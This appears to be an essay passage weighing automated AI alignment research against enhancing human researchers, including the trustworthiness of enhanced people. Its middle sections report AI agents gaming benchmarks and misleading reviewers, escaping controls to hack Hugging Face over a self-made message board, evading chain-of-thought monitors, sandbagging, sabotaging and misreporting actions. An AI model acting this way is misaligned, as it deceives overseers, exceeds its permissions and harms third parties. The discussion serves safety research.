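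Once a model is working, developers monitor it. Most advanced models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A second AI system can read this reasoning along with the model's actions and raise an alarm if the model seems to be planning something it shouldn't. This works only as long as the written reasoning reveals what the model is going to do.

### Handing the research to AI

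In the plan for automated alignment research, AI systems do the research that makes other AI systems safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a common version of the plan before criticising it. Developers build an agent that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that it isn't secretly working against them. They use it to gather evidence about whether a more capable successor is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the successor joins the research and helps assess the next model. People do less and less of the research, until they act more like a funding body that reads scientists' reports and decides what to pay for next.

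The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends this approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone able to build the superintelligence could build the alignment MVP first and then have many fast AI researchers to help with the rest. People who could never have aligned a superintelligence on their own might also be able to build an alignment MVP. They wouldn't have to leave all the research to AI and could still supervise its work.

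### Enhancing the researchers first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think the plan to have AI systems solve alignment will fail. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous. They also argue that nobody has a set of correct answers to train it on, and that nobody could reliably tell whether its solution was safe.

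They propose that the world halt frontier AI development and instead enhance human researchers to "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. A large number of these researchers would work on alignment for years or decades. They would need to be clever enough to design a superintelligence deliberately, rather than growing one through training and hoping it turned out well, but they would not have to be superintelligent themselves.

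Yudkowsky and Soares mainly want researchers who know when they are wrong. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often believed they had discovered how to turn lead into gold and couldn't tell the difference between knowing how and merely thinking they knew. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but a mistake about superintelligence might kill everyone. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects. An enhanced researcher might reason this well more consistently and notice when she was rationalising, so that the designs she expected to work would work.

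They also regard people as "pre-aligned", because a moderately enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else, though that does not settle whether she would be trustworthy. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that smarter people could reduce the danger even if they never solved alignment. They might write better treaties and professional rules, and might speed up medicine and other sciences so much that fewer people would see a reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

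Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancing human intelligence during a halt to AI development. Their proposal is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They doubt that even people far cleverer than Einstein, if AI-assisted medicine soon produced them, could build an aligned superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. They are also unsure that enhancement would work, and they want the world to invest in other alternatives to AI during the halt.

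Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for decades, also favours a pause combined with genetic enhancement. He would like a superintelligence to answer his favourite philosophical questions, but he doesn't know how anyone could make sure it answered them correctly. So he would have the enhanced people begin with metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how its methods can lead to the truth, and also solve the other parts of AI safety. They could then hand the remaining philosophy to AI or decide to do something else.

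Alignment depends on philosophy because a superintelligence that tried to help people would have to decide what helps them. It might have to choose between making people alive today happier and allowing many more people to exist later, and no experiment can show which is better. If it reasoned badly about such questions, it could do enormous harm while trying to help.

Dai once asked several AI models how he would answer a question about delegating philosophy. Although he has published his views for years, only one model got it right on the first try, and that model got it wrong on the second. This was a casual test of models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. His plan also has a difficulty that more intelligence might not remove. Two brilliant philosophers who start with slightly different values could both reason carefully and end up disagreeing more, and the others would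 still need a way to choose between them.

### What the researchers would have to improve

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith offers a simple model for comparing these plans. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, which covers the AIs it could build safely. The developer avoids disaster by keeping the frontier inside the range. Better safety techniques extend the range. The developer uses risk evaluation to learn where the range ends and how close the frontier is to that limit. Restraint keeps the developer from advancing the frontier until doing so is safe.

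He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp to melt the slime and a weak torch to find it, and they can choose to stand still. A better lamp doesn't help explorers who can't see the slime or refuse to wait. With AI, there are also several groups exploring at once, and one careless group could release enough gas to kill the others.

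Carlsmith treats AI labour and enhanced human labour as two inputs to all three of these tasks. AI systems could invent training methods, forecast risks and help countries check that others are keeping to a treaty. Enhanced people could do the same kinds of work, and might be particularly good at designing institutions. But Carlsmith points out that extra AI labour may not change much if governments could already agree on a pause and don't want to. The same is true of enhanced people, who could draft an excellent treaty but might not persuade governments to sign it.

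### What AI researchers have done so far

Anthropic researchers have published the most direct evidence that AI can do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

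Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper describing it before it saw any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then posted its score and code on a forum where the other four could build on them. The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks, using this formula:

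**share of safety gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)**

If training raised a model's rate of honest behaviour from 60 to 90 per cent, the method would have closed three-quarters of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one and ignoring the rest. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

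Across the ten problems, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The best method for each problem also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat the untrained model in almost all the Petri tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

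This comparison favours the AI. The people couldn't see how their ideas performed or revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts on tests with some random variation. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check for damage to other abilities, but the people might have fixed their ideas after seeing the results. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, against 20 per cent for the human proposals, but the 20 per cent is an average over six researchers. The best AI method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct.

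In another test, giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no difference. The agents may still need human research, because all of them had read the human literature. When the researchers removed the literature survey from the work on agreeing with users, the share of the gap closed fell from about 29 to 21 per cent, although they tried this only once. The agents also stayed close to what they had read, and 98 per cent of their methods on that problem were variations on one published technique.

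The experiment most relevant to the long-term plan had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the two models are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, and a human researcher and a superintelligence would be much further apart. The early version had also received some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

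A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer about its actions. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor relied heavily on agents admitting their plans in written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to win could hide its cheating better.

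The study was first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The researchers later removed "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which describes the evidence better. The agents had a score to improve, but rare or new dangerous behaviour may have no benchmark. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which any working model might go through.

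### Research that nobody can score

Much alignment research has no score to improve. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from conceptual research, which includes working out what developers should aim for and how to measure it. He counts benchmark design as conceptual. By that division, people had already done an important part of the conceptual work in Anthropic's study when they chose the ten problems and the tests for each.

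Conceptual work matters most when developers have to decide whether a new model is safe to use. They can't put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something vital to see what happens, so they must judge from indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems working as researchers could get this judgement badly wrong without any of them intending to deceive. For example, they could make a mistake when combining the evidence. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000. But if all five fail whenever the model realises that it is in a test, they could miss it together nearly one time in ten. A safety report that treated the tests as independent could then understate the chance of missing a dangerous model by a factor of thousands, even if it described each test correctly.

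Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for secret plotting in a file called "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots. In Anthropic's study, Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating.

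In ordinary science, researchers correct such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory made it untenable. That mistake wasted some effort, but if developers wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, they may get no chance to correct themselves.

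This is a serious objection to automated research, and it supports Yudkowsky and Soares's wish for people who know when they are wrong. But enhanced researchers would raise a similar problem. Suppose a woman with an IQ of 200 says she is 99 per cent sure that a design is safe. Her colleagues could check whether she had been right 99 per cent of the time when she was this confident about questions in mathematics and physics whose answers are now known. They would still have to assume that her judgement was equally good about superintelligence, where she had no record. Developers have to make the same kind of assumption when they trust an AI on questions they can't check. The assumption may be easier to justify for the woman, because people have long experience of how human judgement carries over from one subject to another, though none with anyone so intelligent.

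Carlsmith would start with AI research that people can check, and use the results to develop better ways of checking. AI agents could run thousands of experiments on how to detect a deceptive model, or on whether AI help lets people spot errors they would otherwise miss. Developers would delegate conceptual work to AI only after experiments had shown that these methods work. He admits that AI help may have limits, since it is hard to imagine it enabling average online workers to judge a new theory in advanced physics. If people are in a similar position when they judge plans for superintelligence, better checking tools may not be enough.

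### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents stuck on a difficult cybersecurity test had attacked another company. It was testing several models with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that separated them from one another and from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), citing an independent investigation, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up themselves.

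The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board were among these 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not. One agent wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", but saw reaching the goal as a reason to continue.

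The people in charge also missed several warnings. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board. Their repairs happened to erase it, and the agents rebuilt it within days.

Alignment research would put agents in similar conditions, with difficult problems, powerful tools and good reasons to share what they learn. The shared forum in Anthropic's August study seemed to improve the results. In a single trial, removing it reduced the share of the gap closed from about 23 to 17 per cent. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reports a study where teams of agents found more effective solutions than single agents but were less aligned. A laboratory that wants the benefits of teamwork among its AI researchers will have to accept some of this danger or find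 a way to prevent it.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't show that automated research must end badly. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its safeguards for public models would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Its investigators could also work out what had happened, largely because the agents had written down their reasoning.

That source of evidence is becoming less dependable. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Yet OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with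 more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That result is reassuring only to the extent that monitors can still detect what the model is doing.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without putting it into text. According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping that reasoning readable.

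Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but more deceptive, and that it misreported its actions in some tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it would carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI had also made the model less inclined to give up early, and the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to make an agent persistent while keeping it within its limits. In Carlsmith's terms, risk evaluation and restraint worked in this case, but safety techniques had fallen behind.

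OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. METR had tested how well OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally, and Zvi's *AI #192* summed up the result as "More work left to do." In early December, the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* carried a report that newer OpenAI models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If that continues, a rising benchmark score could mean that a model behaves better or that it has learned to recognize when it is being tested. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this by rejecting any method that made the model more aware of being tested.

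### Trust, cost and the length of a pause

AI systems are far cheaper as alignment researchers than any enhanced person would be, and they are already doing this work. The table combines Anthropic's figures with the earlier sections' estimates for brain emulation and genetic selection.

| Researcher | Approximate cost | Wait before work can begin |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent in Anthropic's study | $4 an hour, plus computing for experiments | None |
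| Experienced safety researcher | $150 an hour | None |
| Emulated person | $40,000 an hour | Until someone can scan and run a human brain |
| Genetically enhanced person | $100,000 for selection, plus upbringing and pay | About twenty years after the method works |

Even the emulation costs little compared with what companies spend on AI, so these prices would hardly matter if only enhanced people could do the job. The delay matters much more. Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to be slow to develop, and enhanced people with biological brains would also work slowly. Emulations could work faster, so he suggests that people short of time might use AI to speed up the development of emulation. He thinks even this would probably require a significant pause.

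Enhanced people are easier to trust at first. A modestly enhanced scientist would have family and friends who had known her for years, whereas the models behind the Hugging Face attack had existed for only a few months. But developers have the same controls over an AI as they would over an emulated person, and they can also retrain it. These powers are useful as long as developers can tell when something is wrong, which may become harder as models improve, judging by GPT-6 Astra.

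Supporters of enhancement can accept everything in Anthropic's study and still reject the plan to automate alignment. In their view, AI is getting better at the part of the research that was never going to be decisive. If an AI laboratory produced a hundred convincing arguments a day that a superintelligence was safe, and nobody could tell which were sound, an impatient company would just have more chances to find one it liked. These supporters think the world should wait, however long it takes, for people who can judge such arguments.

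Supporters of automation can answer that a plan requiring decades of worldwide restraint is safe only if the restraint lasts. If the halt collapsed after ten years, the enhanced children would still be at school, and AI companies would resume with whatever safety methods they had. Carlsmith also wants restraint, because doing alignment research during very rapid AI progress would be extremely dangerous, but he doubts that the world will manage a long pause. A one-year delay could give AI agents time to do a great deal of useful research but would barely help a programme of genetic enhancement.

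The two sides disagree less about what to do if expert-level research proves inadequate. Carlsmith says the world would then have to give up superintelligence or turn to enhanced people. He also thinks automated research could help show that this was the case, for example by producing evidence of danger strong enough to persuade governments to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that companies have to stop before they build an AI capable of such research, because once they have built it, it might be too late. Both positions therefore depend on when AI becomes dangerous. Carlsmith's plan needs a period in which AI is as good as the best alignment researchers but people can still control it, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such a period.

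## Whether enhanced people could be trusted

Yudkowsky and Soares would let enhanced researchers design a superintelligence, and so decide a great deal about everyone's future. They would trust these researchers over an AI because humans come "pre-aligned". *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the cleverest people have the same basic concern for others as everybody else, so raising someone's intelligence shouldn't require giving her good values as well.

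### What people have in common

People share much the same brain structure, and with it emotions such as sympathy, guilt and fear of disgrace. Nearly all of them grew up depending on adults who taught them to keep promises and not to be cruel. They can also use their own experience of lying to judge whether a colleague is lying, whereas engineers who study a deceptive AI have no comparable experience to draw on.

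Having a human brain doesn't make someone good, since torturers have the same kind of brain as nurses. "Pre-aligned" can mean only that most people care about others to some degree, and that people have long experience of how other people fail. Still, kind behavior is stronger evidence of caring in a person than in an AI. When a person has been kind for thirty years, the most likely explanation is that she cares. Developers can see that a chatbot gives kind answers, but they don't know whether anything inside it resembles kindness.

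The claim gets weaker as the change to the person gets bigger:

| Change | What still supports trust | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 IQ points from choosing an embryo | Millions of similar people already exist | Almost nothing |
| 30 to 50 points, from average to genius | Ordinary brain structure and upbringing, and some living examples | Side effects of an unusual genome |
| An IQ of about 205 | Ordinary brain structure, probably ordinary emotions | Whether other people can understand or check her |
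| Added brain tissue or an AI implant | Her character and memories from before the operation | Where her new wishes come from |
| An edited emulation | Whatever the copying preserved | Almost everything, including her emotions |

Benson-Tilsen wants to stop at about 205. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that changing the process that creates humans has many risks, so nobody should go further than the task requires. But even at 205, nobody has experience of how people behave.

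### How an enhanced person's values might change

A reader of that essay objected that the hard part of alignment is increasing a mind's intelligence without changing what it wants, and that this problem applies to people too. Benson-Tilsen's essay partly answers this. He expects much more value drift in emulations, whose makers have to build a working mind from parts, than in biologically enhanced people, who start with a normal human brain.

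Value drift also means something different for a child whose parents selected her genome, because she has no earlier values to drift from. The danger is that she grows up caring about different things from the child they would otherwise have had. Genetic variants can affect temperament as well as intelligence, so a laboratory might unknowingly select for people who are slightly less troubled by others' distress. This would hardly matter in one child, but it could become a trait of the whole group if thousands of children came from the same stock of cells.

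An adult with an implant can be compared with her earlier self. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay proposing implants that would greatly increase intelligence, argues that her values could become more stable because she would understand her own mind better. A man with depression, for example, wants to enjoy what he used to enjoy but doesn't know how to make his brain do it. He might manage it if he could observe and adjust his own brain. The implant would regularly convert its calculations back into ordinary brain activity so that its user could keep observing her brain. But according to the essay, nobody can yet specify an algorithm for such a device.

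The essay also describes a patient who found that an electrode deep in her brain gave her erotic pleasure, and who pressed the button until she neglected everything else. Control over her own brain did not help her keep to her earlier aims. The essay treats such traps as less dangerous than changes that leave ability intact, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders, because a person caught in such a trap is in no condition to seize power. It offers no way to predict which of these changes would occur.

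### What enhanced people might do with power

Enhanced people could be dangerous even if they were no worse than anyone else. According to the same essay, typical people's values are unstable when they have just gained power. The essay cites no data for this, but many dictators began as reformers, and few people have ever held as much power as the designers of a superintelligence would.

A small enhanced group might also take power deliberately. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) warns that when few people have a technology that makes them more capable, a minority with bad aims may capture it and evade everyone else's control. Even a well-meaning group might begin to act independently of everyone else once it had the advantage. He therefore wants enhancement to be widely available, so that the majority becomes equally capable and can restrain those who break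 its rules. But wide access would take time. If the method were genetic and expensive, few people would benefit at first, and they might have decades to use their advantage. They could take power without an army if they gave officials such good advice that the officials stopped checking it.

The law could affect who is enhanced first. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* warns of new inequality, discrimination and conflict, and reports that more than 40 countries formally prohibit heritable genetic modification. Where responsible governments and parents obey such bans, the first users will tend to be people who ignore them. Benson-Tilsen (2026), *HIA and X-risk part 2*, includes this among many arguments that enhancement could increase the danger from AI. A government that defied international pressure over enhancement might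 also defy rules on AI, and parents who ignored that pressure might be overconfident or want to enlist their children in a cause. Benson-Tilsen collected these arguments to test his own support for enhancement and doesn't believe all of them.

People far outside the normal range of intelligence might also escape the checks that keep most people honest. Society teaches people values, persuades them, notices when they lie and punishes them if necessary. But an auditor can't expose a fraud she can't follow, and a teacher may have little influence over a boy who has found flaws in everything she tells him. Enhanced people might also feel little loyalty to society if other people persecuted them or if society seemed foolish to them. Being the cleverest people alive could make them overconfident about when it was right to break a rule.

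Benson-Tilsen sees both good and bad in having many such people grow up together. In his first essay, he speculates that very clever children often lack friends who can keep up with them, so they are drawn to ambitious projects they can do alone without anyone's permission. A large group of peers would give them company and make them more interested in working with others. In the second, he points out that a close community might share the same mistakes and stop correcting them. Much would depend on whether its members also had friends, families and colleagues outside it.

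Critics object more generally that people who distrust AI because nobody can read its inner workings should distrust a radically altered brain for the same reason. They add that someone with an IQ of 300 and an ordinary appetite for status would be alarming even with an entirely human brain. Defenders answer that people have humane motives, whereas an AI may only produce humane-looking behaviour, and that these motives should survive if enhancement doesn't change the brain too much. This is a good answer for a modestly enhanced scientist, but it gives no reason to trust someone whose brain has been radically altered.

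If a small mistake in a superintelligence's values would be disastrous, ordinary differences between decent people's values might be too, once somebody had enough power to act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this problem because the enhanced researchers in their proposal would not become superintelligent. But those researchers would still choose the superintelligence's values, so differences in their own values would still matter.

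### Choosing people and watching them

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab by enhanced people is a reasonable worry. They think the problem can be solved if the enhanced people are visibly altruistic and charitable from the start, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They claim only that this would be more feasible than controlling a superintelligence whose mind nobody understands, not that it would be easy.

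Choosing altruistic people to enhance works only with methods for adults, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. Benson-Tilsen expects large gains to come from embryos. If editing adult brains reached his ceiling of 30 to 45 points, a scientist with an IQ of 145 would have one of 175 to 190, which might be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's purpose. A laboratory using genetic selection could wait until the children grew up and hire only the trustworthy ones, but the others would be just as clever and could work elsewhere.

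Benson-Tilsen also rejects offering enhancement only to good people. He thinks this would be largely unworkable and would justifiably cause a lot of conflict, so his defence of enhancement assumes that anyone can have it. Yudkowsky and Soares share his aim but rely on different safeguards. A plan with open access could not rely on everyone having good character, but any plan that restricted access would have to justify the inequality.

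Where people can be selected for enhancement, *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests looking for long careers spent helping others, skill at introspection, physical signs of empathy and good reports from friends and relatives. It also suggests enhancing several people together so that one eccentric person doesn't end up in charge. One reader would add a record of being honest and keeping promises despite great personal sacrifice and no expected reward. This reader thinks kindness alone could turn into a wish to replace existing people with happier ones, which a promise to protect existing people would rule out. These criteria are sensible, but an ambitious person who knew about them could spend years building the right record. The criteria also rely on how people behaved when others could still stop them, and they might behave differently once enhanced.

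Enhancing people gradually would give everyone time to notice problems, but doing it with genetic methods would be very slow. If each generation gained 15 IQ points over its parents and had children at 25, a family starting at 145 would take a century to reach 205. Anyone in a hurry because of AI would be tempted to make the change in one step.

A well-designed institution is probably the best of the three safeguards, because it doesn't depend on judging character correctly. It could keep the enhanced researchers away from money, weapons and large computers, divide them into teams that check one another, and leave the final decision to outsiders. The researchers would differ from one another more than copies of the same AI do, so a dishonest proposal would be more likely to be reviewed by someone honest. But people less clever than the researchers would set up the institution. Outsiders would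 have to decide whether to approve a proposal they couldn't fully understand, and they might end up relying on the researchers' word.

### Cleverness without wisdom or kindness

Genetic methods can raise only traits that researchers can measure, and researchers have good tests for IQ but none for wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares the danger of raising IQ alone to that of suddenly giving a three-year-old an adult's strength, which could be disastrous unless she also gets an adult's self-control. Kindness is a separate trait from wisdom, since someone can judge a situation wisely and still not care what happens to the people in it.

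The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a related argument in 2008. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, and science keeps making it easier to kill large numbers of people. In the twentieth century only a few states could destroy the world, but biological weapons and other technologies might give that power to millions of individuals. Suppose one person in a million would use it. The chance that at least one person would do so is about 0.1 per cent if a thousand people have the power and about 63 per cent if a million do, even though almost everyone in that million could be decent.

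Persson and Savulescu concluded that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, treatments that make people more altruistic or just. Suggested treatments include the hormone oxytocin, antidepressants and genetic changes. Persson has since argued that people need stronger moral motives because common-sense morality evolved in small societies with simple tools. A scientist today may know that her work endangers strangers a century from now and still be less troubled by it than by a neighbour's broken leg.

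Gordon and Ragonese point out in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that if safe moral enhancement is a long way off, the argument gives people a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement in the meantime. The philosopher John Harris objected that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay discoveries that save lives. Gordon and Ragonese add that it would also delay moral enhancement, which needs a lot of new science. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, likewise thinks that cleverer scientists might find a way to make people morally better. She also thinks that Persson and Savulescu exaggerate the danger and undervalue the benefits.

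Andersson argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* that moral enhancement would fail because the flaws it is meant to correct would lead people to refuse it. If voters are too selfish to accept sacrifices for the climate, they are unlikely to accept a treatment that would make them willing to. The one person in a million who would use a terrible weapon is even less likely to volunteer, and improving the average person would not stop him. Governments could make the treatment compulsory, but that would let them change their citizens' values, with all the dangers of Rafferty's implants.

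Persson and Savulescu's argument is stronger against open access than against a small, supervised research team, because the danger they describe grows with the number of people who gain the power to do harm. Benson-Tilsen replies to such worries with a reversal test. If making everyone a little less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, then an increase probably would, because it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest. But he also notes the objection that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could do harm.

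He also argues that judgement is a difficult mental task, and that good values depend partly on understanding. People fear used needles because they understand infection, even though they can't see viruses. More intelligent people might come to fear dangerous AI in the same way. He grants that very clever people can also talk themselves into false beliefs, especially about dangers that seem abstract or far away.

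### Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

Some evidence suggests that intelligence helps people cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave volunteers a reasoning test and put the higher and lower scorers in separate groups. Members of each group then played games with one another for money. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. After each round, the same pair had a fixed chance of playing again, so a player could punish a betrayal.

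The higher and lower scorers began by cooperating about equally often. As they gained experience, the higher scorers cooperated more and the lower scorers cooperated less. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also affected how often people cooperated, but only for a while. When the experimenters made further rounds less likely, the difference between the higher and lower scorers disappeared. This suggests that the higher scorers cooperated because they saw that it benefited them.

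A standard formula shows when it pays:

**chance of another round ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)**

T is what a player earns by betraying a partner who cooperates, R is what each earns when both cooperate, and P is what each earns when both betray. The formula assumes that after one betrayal the pair never cooperate again. If T is 5 points, R is 3 and P is 1, cooperating earns at least as much as betraying when the chance of another round is at least one half. But if the betrayer can make sure that nobody ever punishes him, he earns 5 points in every later round as well. P is then effectively 5, the right-hand side has no finite value, and betraying always earns more than cooperating.

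An enhanced group that could seize power permanently would not have to fear retaliation. The volunteers in the cooperation games had roughly equal power, scored within the normal range of intelligence and played for small sums. Their behaviour gives some reason to expect enhanced colleagues to work well together, but it can't show how someone with an IQ of 205 would treat people who couldn't retaliate. Skill at cooperation could also help conspirators trust one another.

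### Why so few clever people work on AI risk

In the discussion beneath *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Wei Dai questioned the judgement of very intelligent people. Assuming that his own IQ is 145, he estimated that about 7.5 million people are cleverer than he is. Hardly any of them, the mathematician Terence Tao included, are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it, but Wei Dai thinks they no longer have that excuse. He concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, depends surprisingly little on intelligence. If so, cleverer people might create new dangers faster than anyone deals with them.

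This is a serious point from someone who still prefers a pause with human enhancement to the alternatives, but the count alone can't establish it. If one person in a million worked on AI risk, but one in ten thousand of the very clever did, almost none of the very clever would be working on it, yet their rate would be a hundred times higher. Some of them may have judged the danger small, and others have ordinary reasons to leave it to someone else, such as a career in another field. Wei Dai has remarked that people adopt moral positions partly to gain status and rarely admit it, a habit that more intelligence might only help them hide.

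Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence is one of several rare abilities, such as philosophical skill, deep empathy and organising large groups. Each seems to need high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence greatly helps people who have those traits but is a poor substitute for them, though hard work and good ideas learned from others can make up some of the difference. He concluded that enhancement is still very valuable, but that supporters should also study the other traits and how upbringing encourages them.

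If he is right, a small programme could easily include nobody with the other traits it needs. If one person in a thousand has those traits, a group of 500 enhanced people would more likely than not include none of them, while a group of 50,000 would include about 50. The larger group would also include far more people whose character nobody had checked.

### The worst that could happen

Some critics say that enhanced people would bring the same problems as superintelligent AI, only more slowly. The slower pace matters a lot, because people who became worried about an enhanced group would probably have years to restrict it, while a misaligned superintelligence might leave them no time. Biologically enhanced people would still need sleep, and raising more of them would take about twenty years, whereas an AI can run as thousands of copies as soon as its owner has enough chips.

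An enhanced group that took over a country would also need other people to grow food, run power stations and obey orders, whereas a superintelligence with enough robots would not. The group would therefore have a reason to keep those people alive, and they could refuse to work. Its members would age, quarrel and die, and most dictatorships have eventually fallen, although one with reliable brain surveillance might last much longer. Human extinction would be permanent, but a society could stop selecting embryos if the children turned out badly, even though it couldn't undo the changes in those already born.

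This comparison is reassuring only as long as the enhanced people don't build a superintelligence. If they built one and got its values wrong, their worst failure would be the same as an AI company's. Yudkowsky and Soares want them to work on building one, so the safeguards would matter most when they announced that their design was ready.

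## Timing, and the effect on the race to build AI

Trustworthy enhanced researchers couldn't help if AGI arrived while they were still at school. A child conceived in 2030 with the help of genetic selection would start research around 2050, so the plan can work only if AGI takes at least that long. The plan also depends on what clever people choose to work on, because some would probably build more powerful AI instead of making AI safer.

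### How fast AI is improving

METR tracks AI progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it took people to do. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued for two years, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold, to roughly two years of one person's work.

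The chart is less informative about work that needs judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Both tasks are much closer to conceptual alignment research than coding is.

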